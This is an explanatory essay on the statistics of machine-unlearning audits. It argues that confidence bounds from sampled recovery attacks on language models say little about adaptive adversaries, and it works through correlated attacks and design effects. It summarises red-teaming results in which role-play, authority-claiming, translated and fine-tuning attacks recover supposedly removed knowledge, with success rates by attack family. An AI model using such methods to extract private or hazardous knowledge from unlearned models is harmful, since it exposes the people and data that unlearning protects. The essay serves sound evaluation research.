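# Why confidence bounds from sampled attacks do not cover adaptive adversaries in unlearning audits

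## Unlearning audits and the confidence bounds they report

Machine unlearning alters a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. Large language models learn from internet text and can reproduce copyrighted passages, private details about people, and technical knowledge that helps someone do harm. Developers who find such knowledge after training want to remove it and leave the rest alone. The forget set is the data or questions that cover the knowledge they want to remove, and the unlearned model is the altered model.

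The thorough way to unlearn is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the forget set. This retrained model never saw the unwanted data, so it serves as the reference for successful unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* that retraining a modern language model is generally infeasible, so developers use approximate methods instead. Some run training in reverse on the forget set to make the unwanted text less probable. Others disturb the model's internal activations when the topic comes up. Certified unlearning comes with a proof that the output is nearly indistinguishable from that of a procedure using only the retained data. The other methods carry no guarantee, so someone has to test the result. In an unlearning audit, the auditor attacks the unlearned model, counts how often the knowledge comes back, and may report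 a confidence bound on that rate.

### Suppression and removal

A model can stop giving an answer while retaining the information needed to produce it. Language models do not store each fact in a separate record that a developer could delete. They store what they have learned across billions of weights, which also serve many other purposes. An unlearning method adjusts these weights until the model does badly on the forget set, and blocking the usual route from question to answer is often enough.

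*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which unlearning suppressed the start of a sensitive answer but left the rest intact. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The unlearned model rarely produced the first token of the answer, but once random sampling did produce it, the model gave high probability to the tokens that followed.

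Other kinds of attack can also recover unlearned knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that multi-hop questions, which reach a fact by way of other facts, often recovered more than direct questions did. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a single step of training on a deleted secret restored it after one kind of edit. That result alone is limited evidence that the secret survived the edit, because training on a secret can also teach it to a model that never had it. Better evidence from the same experiment is that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, still scored 1.000 on the edited model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, meaning that the model withholds the knowledge under ordinary prompting but may still contain it.

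### How an audit runs

The auditor chooses attacks and questions about the forget set, runs the attacks against the unlearned model, and scores the answers. A recovery attack, or "attack", is any procedure meant to bring the removed knowledge back. Input attacks change only the text that the attacker types into the model, such as a rephrased question, a role-play, or a request in another language. Tampering attacks change the model's weights or internal activations, for instance by fine-tuning (a little further training) or by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). According to work cited by Ataee and Triantafillou, quantization can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. Attacks that share a method and differ only in settings or wording form an attack family.

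The way answers are scored can decide the outcome of an audit. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, the reference answers are full sentences in which only a few words are sensitive. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that measures of word overlap gave high marks to answers that got the sensitive fact wrong, so they used a second model to judge whether an answer implied the reference answer. Scoring errors like these distort the count of successes, and no confidence bound corrects for them.

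The count must also be compared with a baseline, since a model can guess the right answer without having seen the data. One question in the same study asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, the unlearned models produced irrelevant text. The worst of 64 random samples from each contained 669, but so did the worst of 64 from the retrained model. On TOFU, the retrained model gave a leaking answer 16.9% of the time with one sample per question, and at least once in 128 samples for an estimated 62.2%. The corresponding figures for a model unlearned with NPO, a widely used method, were 20.6% and 74.5%. Only the gap between the two models' rates is evidence of retained knowledge. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) includes this comparison by defining residual knowledge as a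 ratio between the behaviour of the unlearned model and that of the retrained model.

### From a count to a bound

The auditor draws attacks from a probability distribution D, called the attack distribution. For a fixed model, set of questions and scoring rule, p_D is the probability that an attack drawn from D succeeds. The auditor cannot observe p_D, only the number of successes k in n attempts. If the attempts are independent, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

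The standard way to turn k and n into an upper bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Choose a tolerated error rate α, say 0.05. The upper bound u is the success rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability exactly α:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = α

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. At any rate above u, a count of k or fewer would have probability below α, so the auditor rules those rates out. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives the equivalent form that software uses, in which u is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

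When every attack fails, k is zero and a single term of the sum remains. All n attacks fail with probability (1 − u)^n. Setting this equal to α and solving gives

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

Suppose an auditor draws 300 attacks independently from D and all 300 fail. With α = 0.05, the 300th root of 0.05 is 0.99006, so the 95% upper bound is 0.00994, or about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, which here is 1%. One success in the 300 would have raised the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 attacks with no successes.

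The 95% means that if an auditor repeated the whole audit many times, with fresh attacks each time, the bound would be at or above the true p_D in at least 95% of the repetitions. The probability of 300 failures in a row is about 0.2% if p_D is 2%, 4.9% if p_D is 1%, and 22% if p_D is 0.5%. The 1% case falls just under 5%, which is why 300 failures give a 95% bound of about 1%. They are strong evidence against a p_D of 2% but almost none against a p_D of 0.5%. The 95% is not the share of attacks that fail, or the probability that this particular model has a p_D below 1%. Calculating that probability would require a prior view of how likely different values of p_D were.

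As Scholz observes, the statement therefore contains two probabilities. The confidence level concerns chance in the data already collected. The rate concerns, in his words, "future operations under the same set of conditions", so the bound applies only if those conditions stay the same. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the zero-event formula for small drug trials and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no adverse events were seen. In their example, none of seven patients had hearing loss, which shows only that the true rate is below 31%, at 90% confidence.

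Two audits with the same results can report different upper bounds, because an interval with both a lower and an upper end usually splits α between them. When no attack succeeds, the upper end of such an interval is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. For the 300 failures, it gives 1.2% instead of the one-sided 1%.

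### The question, the attack and the random output

Each of the 300 attempts combines a question from the forget set, an attack, and an output that the model generates partly at random. An auditor can draw any of these afresh for each attempt or hold it fixed. The formula gives the same 1% either way, but what the 1% refers to depends on which of them the auditor redraws.

| Drawn afresh for each attempt | Held fixed | What the bound covers |
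|---|---|---|
| The random output | One question, one attack | The leak rate of that question under that attack |
| The attack, with one output each | One question | The mean success rate over D for that question |
| The question, with one output each | One attack | The mean success rate of that attack over the population of questions |
| Question, attack and output | Only the model and the scoring rule | The mean success rate over all three, as the auditor drew them |

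If 20 of the 100 questions in a forget set leak in every answer and the other 80 never leak, an auditor who picks one question at random and samples 300 outputs has an 80% chance of seeing no leaks. The resulting bound of 1% is correct for that question, but the leak rate across the forget set is 20%. An auditor who instead drew a question at random for each of the 300 attempts would have less than a one in 10^28 chance of missing the leak. The first auditor sampled only one question, and more outputs from it would not increase the number of questions sampled. Similarly, a thousand outputs from one jailbreak prompt are a sample of only one prompt.

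Statisticians who work on AI evaluation have begun to insist on this distinction. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Confidence intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, considers three sources of variation close to those above: the choice of questions, randomness between runs, and prompt design. Its confidence intervals cover only the choice of questions.

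Bounding each question separately also differs from bounding all of them together. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) draws a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts and computes a 99% bound for each prompt. It explicitly does not claim 99% confidence for the 50 bounds jointly, and rightly so, because with a 1% chance of error on each, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong can be as high as 50%.

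### The first formal bounds on leakage after unlearning

The best-known application of these bounds to unlearning is *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024). At the time, evaluators mostly tested unlearned models with greedy decoding, which gives the same answer to a question every time. Deployed models usually sample their answers, so a model might pass the test and still leak to some of its users.

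Their procedure samples n answers from the model to one question and marks each as leaking or not. If S_n answers leak, their "binary leakage bound" is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S_n + 1 and n − S_n, which is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. They also offer a version for graded leakage scores between 0 and 1. It bounds the probability of leaking more than a chosen amount x by the share of sampled answers above x plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). The graded version is much looser when leaks are rare. At their default settings of 1,024 answers and α = 0.01, a sample with no leaks gives a binary bound of 0.45% and a graded bound of 4.7%.

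For their main unlearning result, Scholten and colleagues tested a version of the language model Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. They asked it questions about Harry Potter and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding showed no leak, but with sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. These high bounds are unlikely to be due to small samples, which can also raise an upper bound, because with 1,024 answers the bound passes 10% only when about 80 of them contain the keyword. The finding did a lot to discredit greedy decoding as a test of unlearning.

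The researchers asked each question as written and sampled the model's random output, without mounting an attack in the ordinary sense. Each bound therefore applies only to a single question in a single wording. They acknowledge as a limitation that the framework analyses output distributions for fixed inputs and cannot assess them for every possible input. They leave inputs within a certain edit distance of the tested ones to future work.

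Reisizadeh and colleagues later objected that a rate per answer understates the risk from someone who asks repeatedly, and measured the chance of at least one leak in k answers. If each answer leaks independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A sample of 1,024 answers with no leaks still allows a leak rate of 0.45%, and at that rate someone who asks 128 times has about a 44% chance of seeing a leak. Reisizadeh's group also scored answers by meaning where keywords or word overlap would mislead. In their tests, the entropy-based remedy from Scholten's group, which makes the model's answers less varied, leaked slightly more than the plain NPO method it builds on.

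Nazeri and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and addressed a different weakness. When harmful outputs are very rare, ordinary sampling finds none, so the lower bound on their probability is zero and therefore uninformative. They searched the tree of possible outputs for harmful ones and added up their exact probabilities, which gives a lower bound that does not depend on luck. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) samples the prompts too. It is a programming language in which an auditor can define a distribution over prompts and draw independent samples from it. For one privacy test, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues combined those samples with a verifier that computes a guarantee over the model's whole output distribution for a given prompt. They concluded with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. That figure accounts for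 randomness in both the prompt and the output, for prompts drawn from the distribution they defined.

### Four conditions

A sampled bound is an upper confidence bound on the success rate of attacks drawn from D. It follows from a theorem, so an auditor who meets the theorem's conditions can rely on it. It describes the danger from real attackers only if four assumptions hold.

1. **D is the relevant distribution.** The bound limits p_D, and D is whatever the auditor sampled from. Someone who picks attacks differently has a different success rate, and the auditor's 300 failures are not a sample of that person's attempts.

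2. **The draws are independent.** The expression (1 − u)^n multiplies the failure probability by itself n times, which is legitimate only if the outcome of one attack carries no information about the next. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may fail for one shared reason.

3. **The average is what matters.** A p_D of 1% fits a model on which every attack works one time in a hundred. It fits equally well a model on which 1% of attacks work every time and the rest never do. An adaptive adversary, who chooses attacks in the light of the defence, the model or its earlier responses, will care a great deal which of the two it is.

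4. **The model was fixed before the draw.** If developers see which attacks succeed, adjust the model and count again on the same attacks, the second count no longer follows the binomial distribution. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) shows the discipline this takes in a neighbouring problem, the choice of a prompt for a safety filter. Its authors settle the candidate prompts before they touch the certification sample. They then divide the tolerated error among all the candidates, so that choosing the best performer afterwards does not invalidate its bound.

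## The attack distribution and the attackers it stands for

Whether a sampled bound applies to real attackers depends on where the attack distribution D came from. A pollster can sample from a list of a country's registered voters, but an auditor has no list of the attacks that people will try on a given model, let alone how often they will try each one.

### How auditors build D

Auditors usually assemble D by hand. They collect attack methods from earlier papers, write a few prompt templates for each, decide how many prompts each template will contribute, and insert questions from the forget set. Randomness comes in only at the end, through the choice of questions or wordings and the model's sampled output. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the developers of TAR, a defence against fine-tuning attacks, chose 28 test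 adversaries, most of which were fine-tuning runs with different settings. Auditors who use the Lumos programming language have to write D down, which makes their choices visible, but they still make those choices themselves.

Statisticians call this a convenience sample. The attacks are in it because the auditor knew of them and could run them. If D gives attack family j the weight w_j, and attacks from that family succeed with probability p_j, then

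p_D = w_1 · p_1 + w_2 · p_2 + … + w_m · p_m

The success rates p_j depend on the model and the scoring rule, but the auditor chooses the weights w_j. Suppose direct questions leak 0.1% of the time and role-play prompts leak 20% of the time. For the same model, an auditor who draws 95% direct questions and 5% role-play has a p_D of 1.1%, and one who draws equal numbers has a p_D of 10%. Drawing more attacks makes either estimate more precise but doesn't show which mixture resembles the attackers.

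### The same models under two distributions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested the same unlearned models with two very different sets of prompts. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on all 200 fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark and then applied several unlearning methods, four of which change the model's weights (NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU). The four models produced by these methods scored between 0.765 and 0.999 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles a retrained one. The forget set for the attacks was 40 questions about two of the fictitious authors.

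In one test, the researchers translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Discarding one poor translation left 279 questions for each of the four models, or 1,116 answers in all. The researchers counted 33 of these answers (about 3%) as leaks.

The other test used eight suites of English prompts. Some prompts claimed authority or imitated system instructions. Others posed a hypothetical, offered multiple choices, or presented the question as an encyclopedia entry to complete. A second language model wrote the prompts and reworded the ones that failed. The success rate, averaged over the eight suites, ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU. It was 87.5% for the base model without unlearning.

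| Prompts | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated questions | 2.9% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Multiple-choice suite | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Eight suites, equally weighted | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Most successful suite | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

If the 1,116 translated questions were independent draws, they would support a 95% upper bound of about 4%. That bound could be correct for plain translated questions without applying to questions asked in English by someone who claims to be an academic.

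The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests used different scoring rules. For the translations, an answer counted as a leak if its word overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. For the English attacks, a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Gupta and colleagues warn against treating the figures as directly equivalent. An answer in Arabic or Japanese would also share few words with an English reference, even if it revealed the same information. None of the answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as leaks.

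The judge made mistakes too. One annotator checked ten of the English answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one disagreement, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the answer 0.739. In another, the model gave the correct fact and scored 0.190, just under the threshold. The researchers picked the ten answers for variety, so seven in ten does not estimate the judge's accuracy. Even if they had picked the answers at random, seven agreements would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Rewording failed prompts and trying again also gives the judge more chances to wrongly report a leak.

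Some of the successes may be guesses, and the study has no attack results for a retrained model to show how many. In its main example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an answer the name alone suggests.

The differences among the eight suites are better evidence that D matters, because the same judge scored all of them. AltPO leaked on 45% of the multiple-choice prompts and 90% of the prompts that claimed authority. Weighting the suites equally is one of several reasonable ways to average the results. Leaving out the multiple-choice suite would raise NPO's average from 72.8% to 76.4%, and giving equal weight to each of the researchers' four categories of suites would raise RMU's from 84.3% to 87.3%.

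### Inputs that occur and inputs that someone chooses

Reliability engineers routinely test software on inputs sampled from a distribution that has a physical source. For the control software of a chemical plant, the distribution describes which sensor readings the software will receive and how often. Engineers call it the operational profile. A fault is a set of inputs on which the software fails, and the failure rate is the probability of that set under the profile. The rate depends on the environment as well as the software, so the same program can be reliable in one plant and unreliable in another. But testing the software at a given temperature does not change how often the reactor reaches that temperature.

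Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to carry this approach over to security. In place of the usage environment, they put the population of attackers. In place of time, they put effort, which includes an attacker's money, hours and skill, because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security of the system is the function

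R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e.

The operational profile posed a problem for the analogy. Attackers abandon a method once it seems exhausted, so its probability falls. As they learn about the system, they also invent attacks that neither they nor its owner had imagined at the start, so the probability of those attacks rises from zero. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile found in reliability work. Similarly, in *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche label models that treat failures as independent random events with known distributions "Not OK for attacks", though they accept them for hardware faults and, roughly, for software bugs.

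An example from the 1993 paper, with numbers added, shows how much an attacker's memory of past guesses can matter. An attacker guesses at random among 10,000 possible passwords and never repeats a guess. The first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but after 9,000 failures the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance. An analyst who assumed a fixed profile would put the chance of a breach within 10,000 guesses at 63%, when it is actually 100%.

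Attackers can also react to the defender's assessment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replies to risk analysts who saw "no fundamental difference" between assigning probabilities to attacks and assigning them to natural hazards. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, and chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A published unlearning audit helps attackers in a similar way, since they can skip the attacks it lists as having failed.

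Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem if attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. An attacker who knows only this chooses B, so the defender protects against B. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work has a 40% chance of learning that it won't, and then turns to A. Under the losses Brown and Cox assume, protecting only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. The defender's 60% estimate was accurate, but the defender could not predict from it which plan the attacker would choose. Anyone with a copy of an unlearned model's weights is in a similar position to this attacker, because they can test attacks in private.

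Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) showed in *Nature plays with dice* that the best way to spend a limited defence budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an adversary. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the priority sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. By the same logic, a developer worried about ordinary users would first fix the phrasings they type most often, while one worried about attackers would start with the encyclopedia-style prompts that succeeded 95% of the time against RMU, even if ordinary users hardly ever typed one.

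### When there is a population behind D

Some leaks involve no attacker, as when a user asks an innocent question and receives someone's home address. Littlewood and colleagues separate such accidental breaches from other kinds as the easiest to model, because reliability methods apply to them directly. Qi and colleagues make a similar distinction for models with published weights, between an average user who removes a safeguard by accident and an adversary who tries to remove it.

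For accidental leaks, a developer can take D from logged traffic. The log records how often real users send each kind of prompt, so a random sample from it supports a bound on the share of similar future conversations that will leak, as long as the users stay much the same. The sample must also contain enough relevant prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 touches on the forget set, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none. The auditor would then report a bound of 1% without having tested the unlearning. Sampling only from prompts that touch on the forget set avoids this.

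Logged traffic also includes attackers' prompts, but only in proportion to their share of the traffic. Suppose one relevant prompt in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds 80% of the time, and nobody else sees a leak. Then p_D is 0.08%, and a sample of 300 prompts has a 79% chance of showing no leaks. The resulting bound fairly describes the service as a whole but would badly mislead anyone who applied it to the attacker.

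Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) come close to this position in arguing for statistical guarantees in unlearning, though they don't rely on logged traffic. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, they argue that developers should stop trying to match a retrained model, because it can also produce unwanted output by generalising from other data, and should instead certify what the deployed model produces. They would like a developer to be able to certify, for example, that a system emits a user's private information with a probability of at most 1%. Their definition requires the model's outputs to be acceptable at a stated rate on retained data and unacceptable at a stated rate on forgotten data.

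The second rate is an average over the distribution of the forget data, and an outsider could check it with labelled test examples. It would describe ordinary use only if users' questions resembled those examples. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that test data may not match deployment when someone deliberately probes the forget set, but they think statistical methods that tolerate a shift in the data can manage the problem. They leave adversaries mainly to separate research on preventing the reconstruction of training data from a model's weights. This leaves a gap, because the attackers in the TOFU experiment only typed questions and read the outputs, without using the weights.

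There is also a case for using probabilities when attackers are involved. Littlewood and colleagues doubted whether their own contrast was decisive, because a system's owner sees unexpected inputs arrive in either case. If many attackers each make a small effort, one after another, the attacks may look fairly steady to the owner. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, adds that adapting to a defence takes resources. He considers probabilistic methods very useful in practice once an analyst assumes realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources.

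Herley's main argument also helps explain why a bound should always be stated with its attack distribution D. A successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the attack that defeats it may not have happened yet. The claim that a system is insecure therefore can't be refuted, so defenders who act on such claims keep adding precautions and never find grounds to drop one. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a claim should hold, so that evidence can count against it. "At most 1% of attacks drawn from D succeed" meets that standard, because a second auditor could draw new attacks and find that 5% succeed. Failed attacks can never confirm the unqualified claim "This model has forgotten," though one successful attack can refute it.

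### Standards that define attackers by their means

An auditor can also describe attackers by what they can do, without estimating how often they do it. European data protection law takes this approach. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the law's application consistent across countries, when an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two requirements. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Regulators must judge both in light of "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

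The word "likelihood" allows for measured rates, but the second phrase prevents the developer from choosing which attacks count. A low leak rate under plain questions would not be enough if people could reasonably be expected to use role-play prompts. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's summary, regulators should use objective factors, including the context in which the developer releases the model, to decide which means are likely. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, from another law firm, adds that the assessment should account for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. On that reading, a developer who keeps the weights private might still have to consider fine-tuning attacks by someone who obtains them.

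The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data but then made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of operating it afterwards. Unlearning is an obvious way to attempt this, and regulators would then have to decide whether it had worked. The EDPB's opinion lists resistance to state-of-the-art attacks among the evidence a developer can give them.

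Burglary ratings for safes are more specific about the attacker's means, and Qi and colleagues suggest them as a model for claims about AI safeguards. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The manufacturer AmSec summarises the requirements in its *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog* as 15 minutes of net working time with tools including hand tools, picking tools, portable electric tools and carbide drills. UL's standard for the rating (2009) limits TL-15 to attacks on the door and front face. Other classes cover attacks on the whole body, or attacks with torches and explosives.

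The rating rests on a threat model, which states the access, tools, knowledge and budget that the tester assumes an attacker to have. It does not depend on how many burglars own a carbide drill. The testers are better informed than most burglars. According to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*, they study the safe's drawings and engineering specifications and have about 20 minutes to plan before they begin. If they fail, a burglar with the same tools, less information and no more skill will probably fail too. A bound on p_D does not support the same inference, because a less skilled attacker may use a prompt to which D gave little weight.

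An unlearning audit modeled on this approach would report that specialists with a stated kind of access, a list of published attack tools, and a fixed budget of hours and computing power had failed to recover the knowledge. The result would still depend on the specialists' skill, since a more inventive team might have succeeded within the same limits. It would also go out of date faster than a safe's burglary rating, because burglars' tools change slowly, while a new jailbreak can spread to every attacker within days of its publication.

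## Independent and correlated attacks

A sampled bound treats 300 failed attacks as 300 separate pieces of evidence. This is valid only if the outcomes are independent, meaning that on a fixed model the result of one attack does not change the probability that another succeeds.

Similar attacks are usually not independent. Thirty paraphrases of one role-play prompt may all fail because the model refuses role-play. Thirty outputs from one prompt with different random seeds all depend on that prompt's leak rate. Fine-tuning runs with neighbouring learning rates push the weights in nearly the same direction. Questions about one person may all fail because the model no longer recognises the name. Attacks that look different may also exploit related weaknesses. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that three components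 explain 89% of the variation in attack success.

Correlation between attack outcomes depends on how the auditor draws the attacks as well as on how similar they are. If the auditor picks a family at random for every attempt, and then one attack from it, the outcomes are independent even if some families come up several times. Auditors more often choose a few families and write many attacks for each. Outcomes within a family are then correlated because they all depend on the same choice of family.

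### Ten families and 300 attacks

Suppose an auditor draws ten families at random from a large population of families and runs 30 attacks from each. Suppose also that the members of a family always succeed or fail together. The first attack from each family then settles the result of the other 29, so the audit contains ten draws, and if all 300 attacks fail the 95% upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

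or about 26%, where the formula for 300 independent attacks gives about 1%. If a fifth of all families worked against this model, ten random families would still all fail 11% of the time.

The 1% figure would be valid if D contained only those ten families, in equal shares, because the auditor would have tested every family in D. But the bound would then apply only to those ten families. An auditor who reports it as a bound on role-play, translation or fine-tuning attacks in general is treating the ten families as a sample from a larger set.

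Engineers who test safety-critical software face the same problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which the software fails a test with probability x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. The probability of n tests without a failure is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

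When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is 1, the expression equals 1 − x for any n, so tests after the first add no information. In an unlearning audit, a leak corresponds to a software failure. Suppose that after one attack leaks, the next leaks with probability 0.9, as might happen when each attack on an auditor's list resembles the one before. Then 300 attacks without a leak give a bound of 8.8%.

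### The design effect

Most families fall between full independence and complete agreement. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks in the same family, with 0 for independence and 1 for complete agreement, and let each family contribute m attacks. If one outcome has variance σ², the sum of m outcomes has variance

m · σ² + m(m − 1) · ρσ² = m · σ² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. It shows how much correlation inflates the variance, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

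n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians use this quantity because they often interview several people in the same district. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, put the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson interval in place of the raw count. For ten families of 30 attacks with no successes, the same substitution gives these bounds:

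| ρ | Effective draws | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.3 | 31 | 9.2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Adding attacks to the same families soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.3, running 300 attacks from each of the ten families, 3,000 in all, lowers the bound only from 9.2% to 8.7%. Spreading the original 300 attacks over 100 families, three to a family, lowers it to 1.6%.

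The substitution is approximate. The design effect describes the variance of the success rate, but a zero-success bound depends on the probability of seeing no successes, which ρ does not determine. If 74% of families never work and attacks from the other 26% succeed about 37% of the time, ρ is 0.3 and the exact bound is 9.5%, close to the table's figure. If the families' success rates instead follow a beta distribution, which allows for many intermediate rates, the exact bound at the same ρ is 4.5%.

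### Clustered standard errors

When some attacks succeed, an auditor can estimate the effect of correlation from the results. Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for this purpose in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language model evaluations. A standard error measures how far an average is likely to stray from its true value by chance. The clustered version starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds

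(1/n²) · sum over pairs in the same cluster of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i and s_j are two scores, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller describes the result as a sliding scale, from full independence to the point where each cluster counts as a single observation.

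In tests of Anthropic models, the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark that asks several questions about each passage of text. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the effective sample was about a ninth of the nominal one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error rose by a factor of 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5. The 1,116 answers to translated TOFU questions similarly come from only 40 original questions, so the 4% bound, which treats the answers as independent, is probably too low.

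Repeated sampling has a similar limit. In Miller's worked example, question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and sampling each question many times can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. An analyst who treated every answer as a new question would miss this limit. The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses decades-old statistical methods to make the correction easy to apply to evaluation results.

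The correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small evaluations and found that intervals built from clustered standard errors contained the true value less often than they should. Intervals from a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured that model because they had generated the data from it.

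### When every attack fails

Clustered standard errors cannot correct for correlation between attacks when every attack fails. All the scores and their average are zero, so every term in the formula is zero, and so is the estimated standard error. The results would look the same whether the 300 attacks were independent or all copies of one attack. Correlation shows up as successes concentrated in some families, so it can't be detected when there are no successes.

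Survey practice offers little help here because, as Parker and colleagues explain, a count of zero makes the estimated variance zero and leaves the effective sample size undefined. Their standard uses the raw sample size instead and flags the result for review by a statistician. An unlearning auditor who used the raw sample size but skipped the review would report the 1% bound again, however correlated the attacks were.

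An auditor therefore has to estimate ρ another way, for example by running the same attacks on models where some of them succeed, such as the original model before unlearning or one altered by a weaker method. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) provides a suitable statistical model for the results, in which success probabilities across prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The correlation ρ between two attempts on the same prompt is then 1/(a + b + 1). With an average success rate of 10% and ρ = 0.3, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 35% if each uses a different prompt and 64% if they all use the same one.

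A borrowed ρ may not fit the audited model. For the TOFU attacks by Gupta and colleagues, a standard analysis of variance on the reported success rates of the eight suites gives a within-suite correlation of 0.014 for the model unlearned with RMU and 0.107 for the one unlearned with AltPO. If 320 attacks in the same layout had all failed on a new model, the bound would be 1.4% with the first value and 4.7% with the second. Eight suites are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and a correlation measured where most attacks succeed may differ from one measured where almost none do. The four models also differed in which combinations of question and suite leaked most. Across these combinations, the correlation between two models' leakage scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.29.

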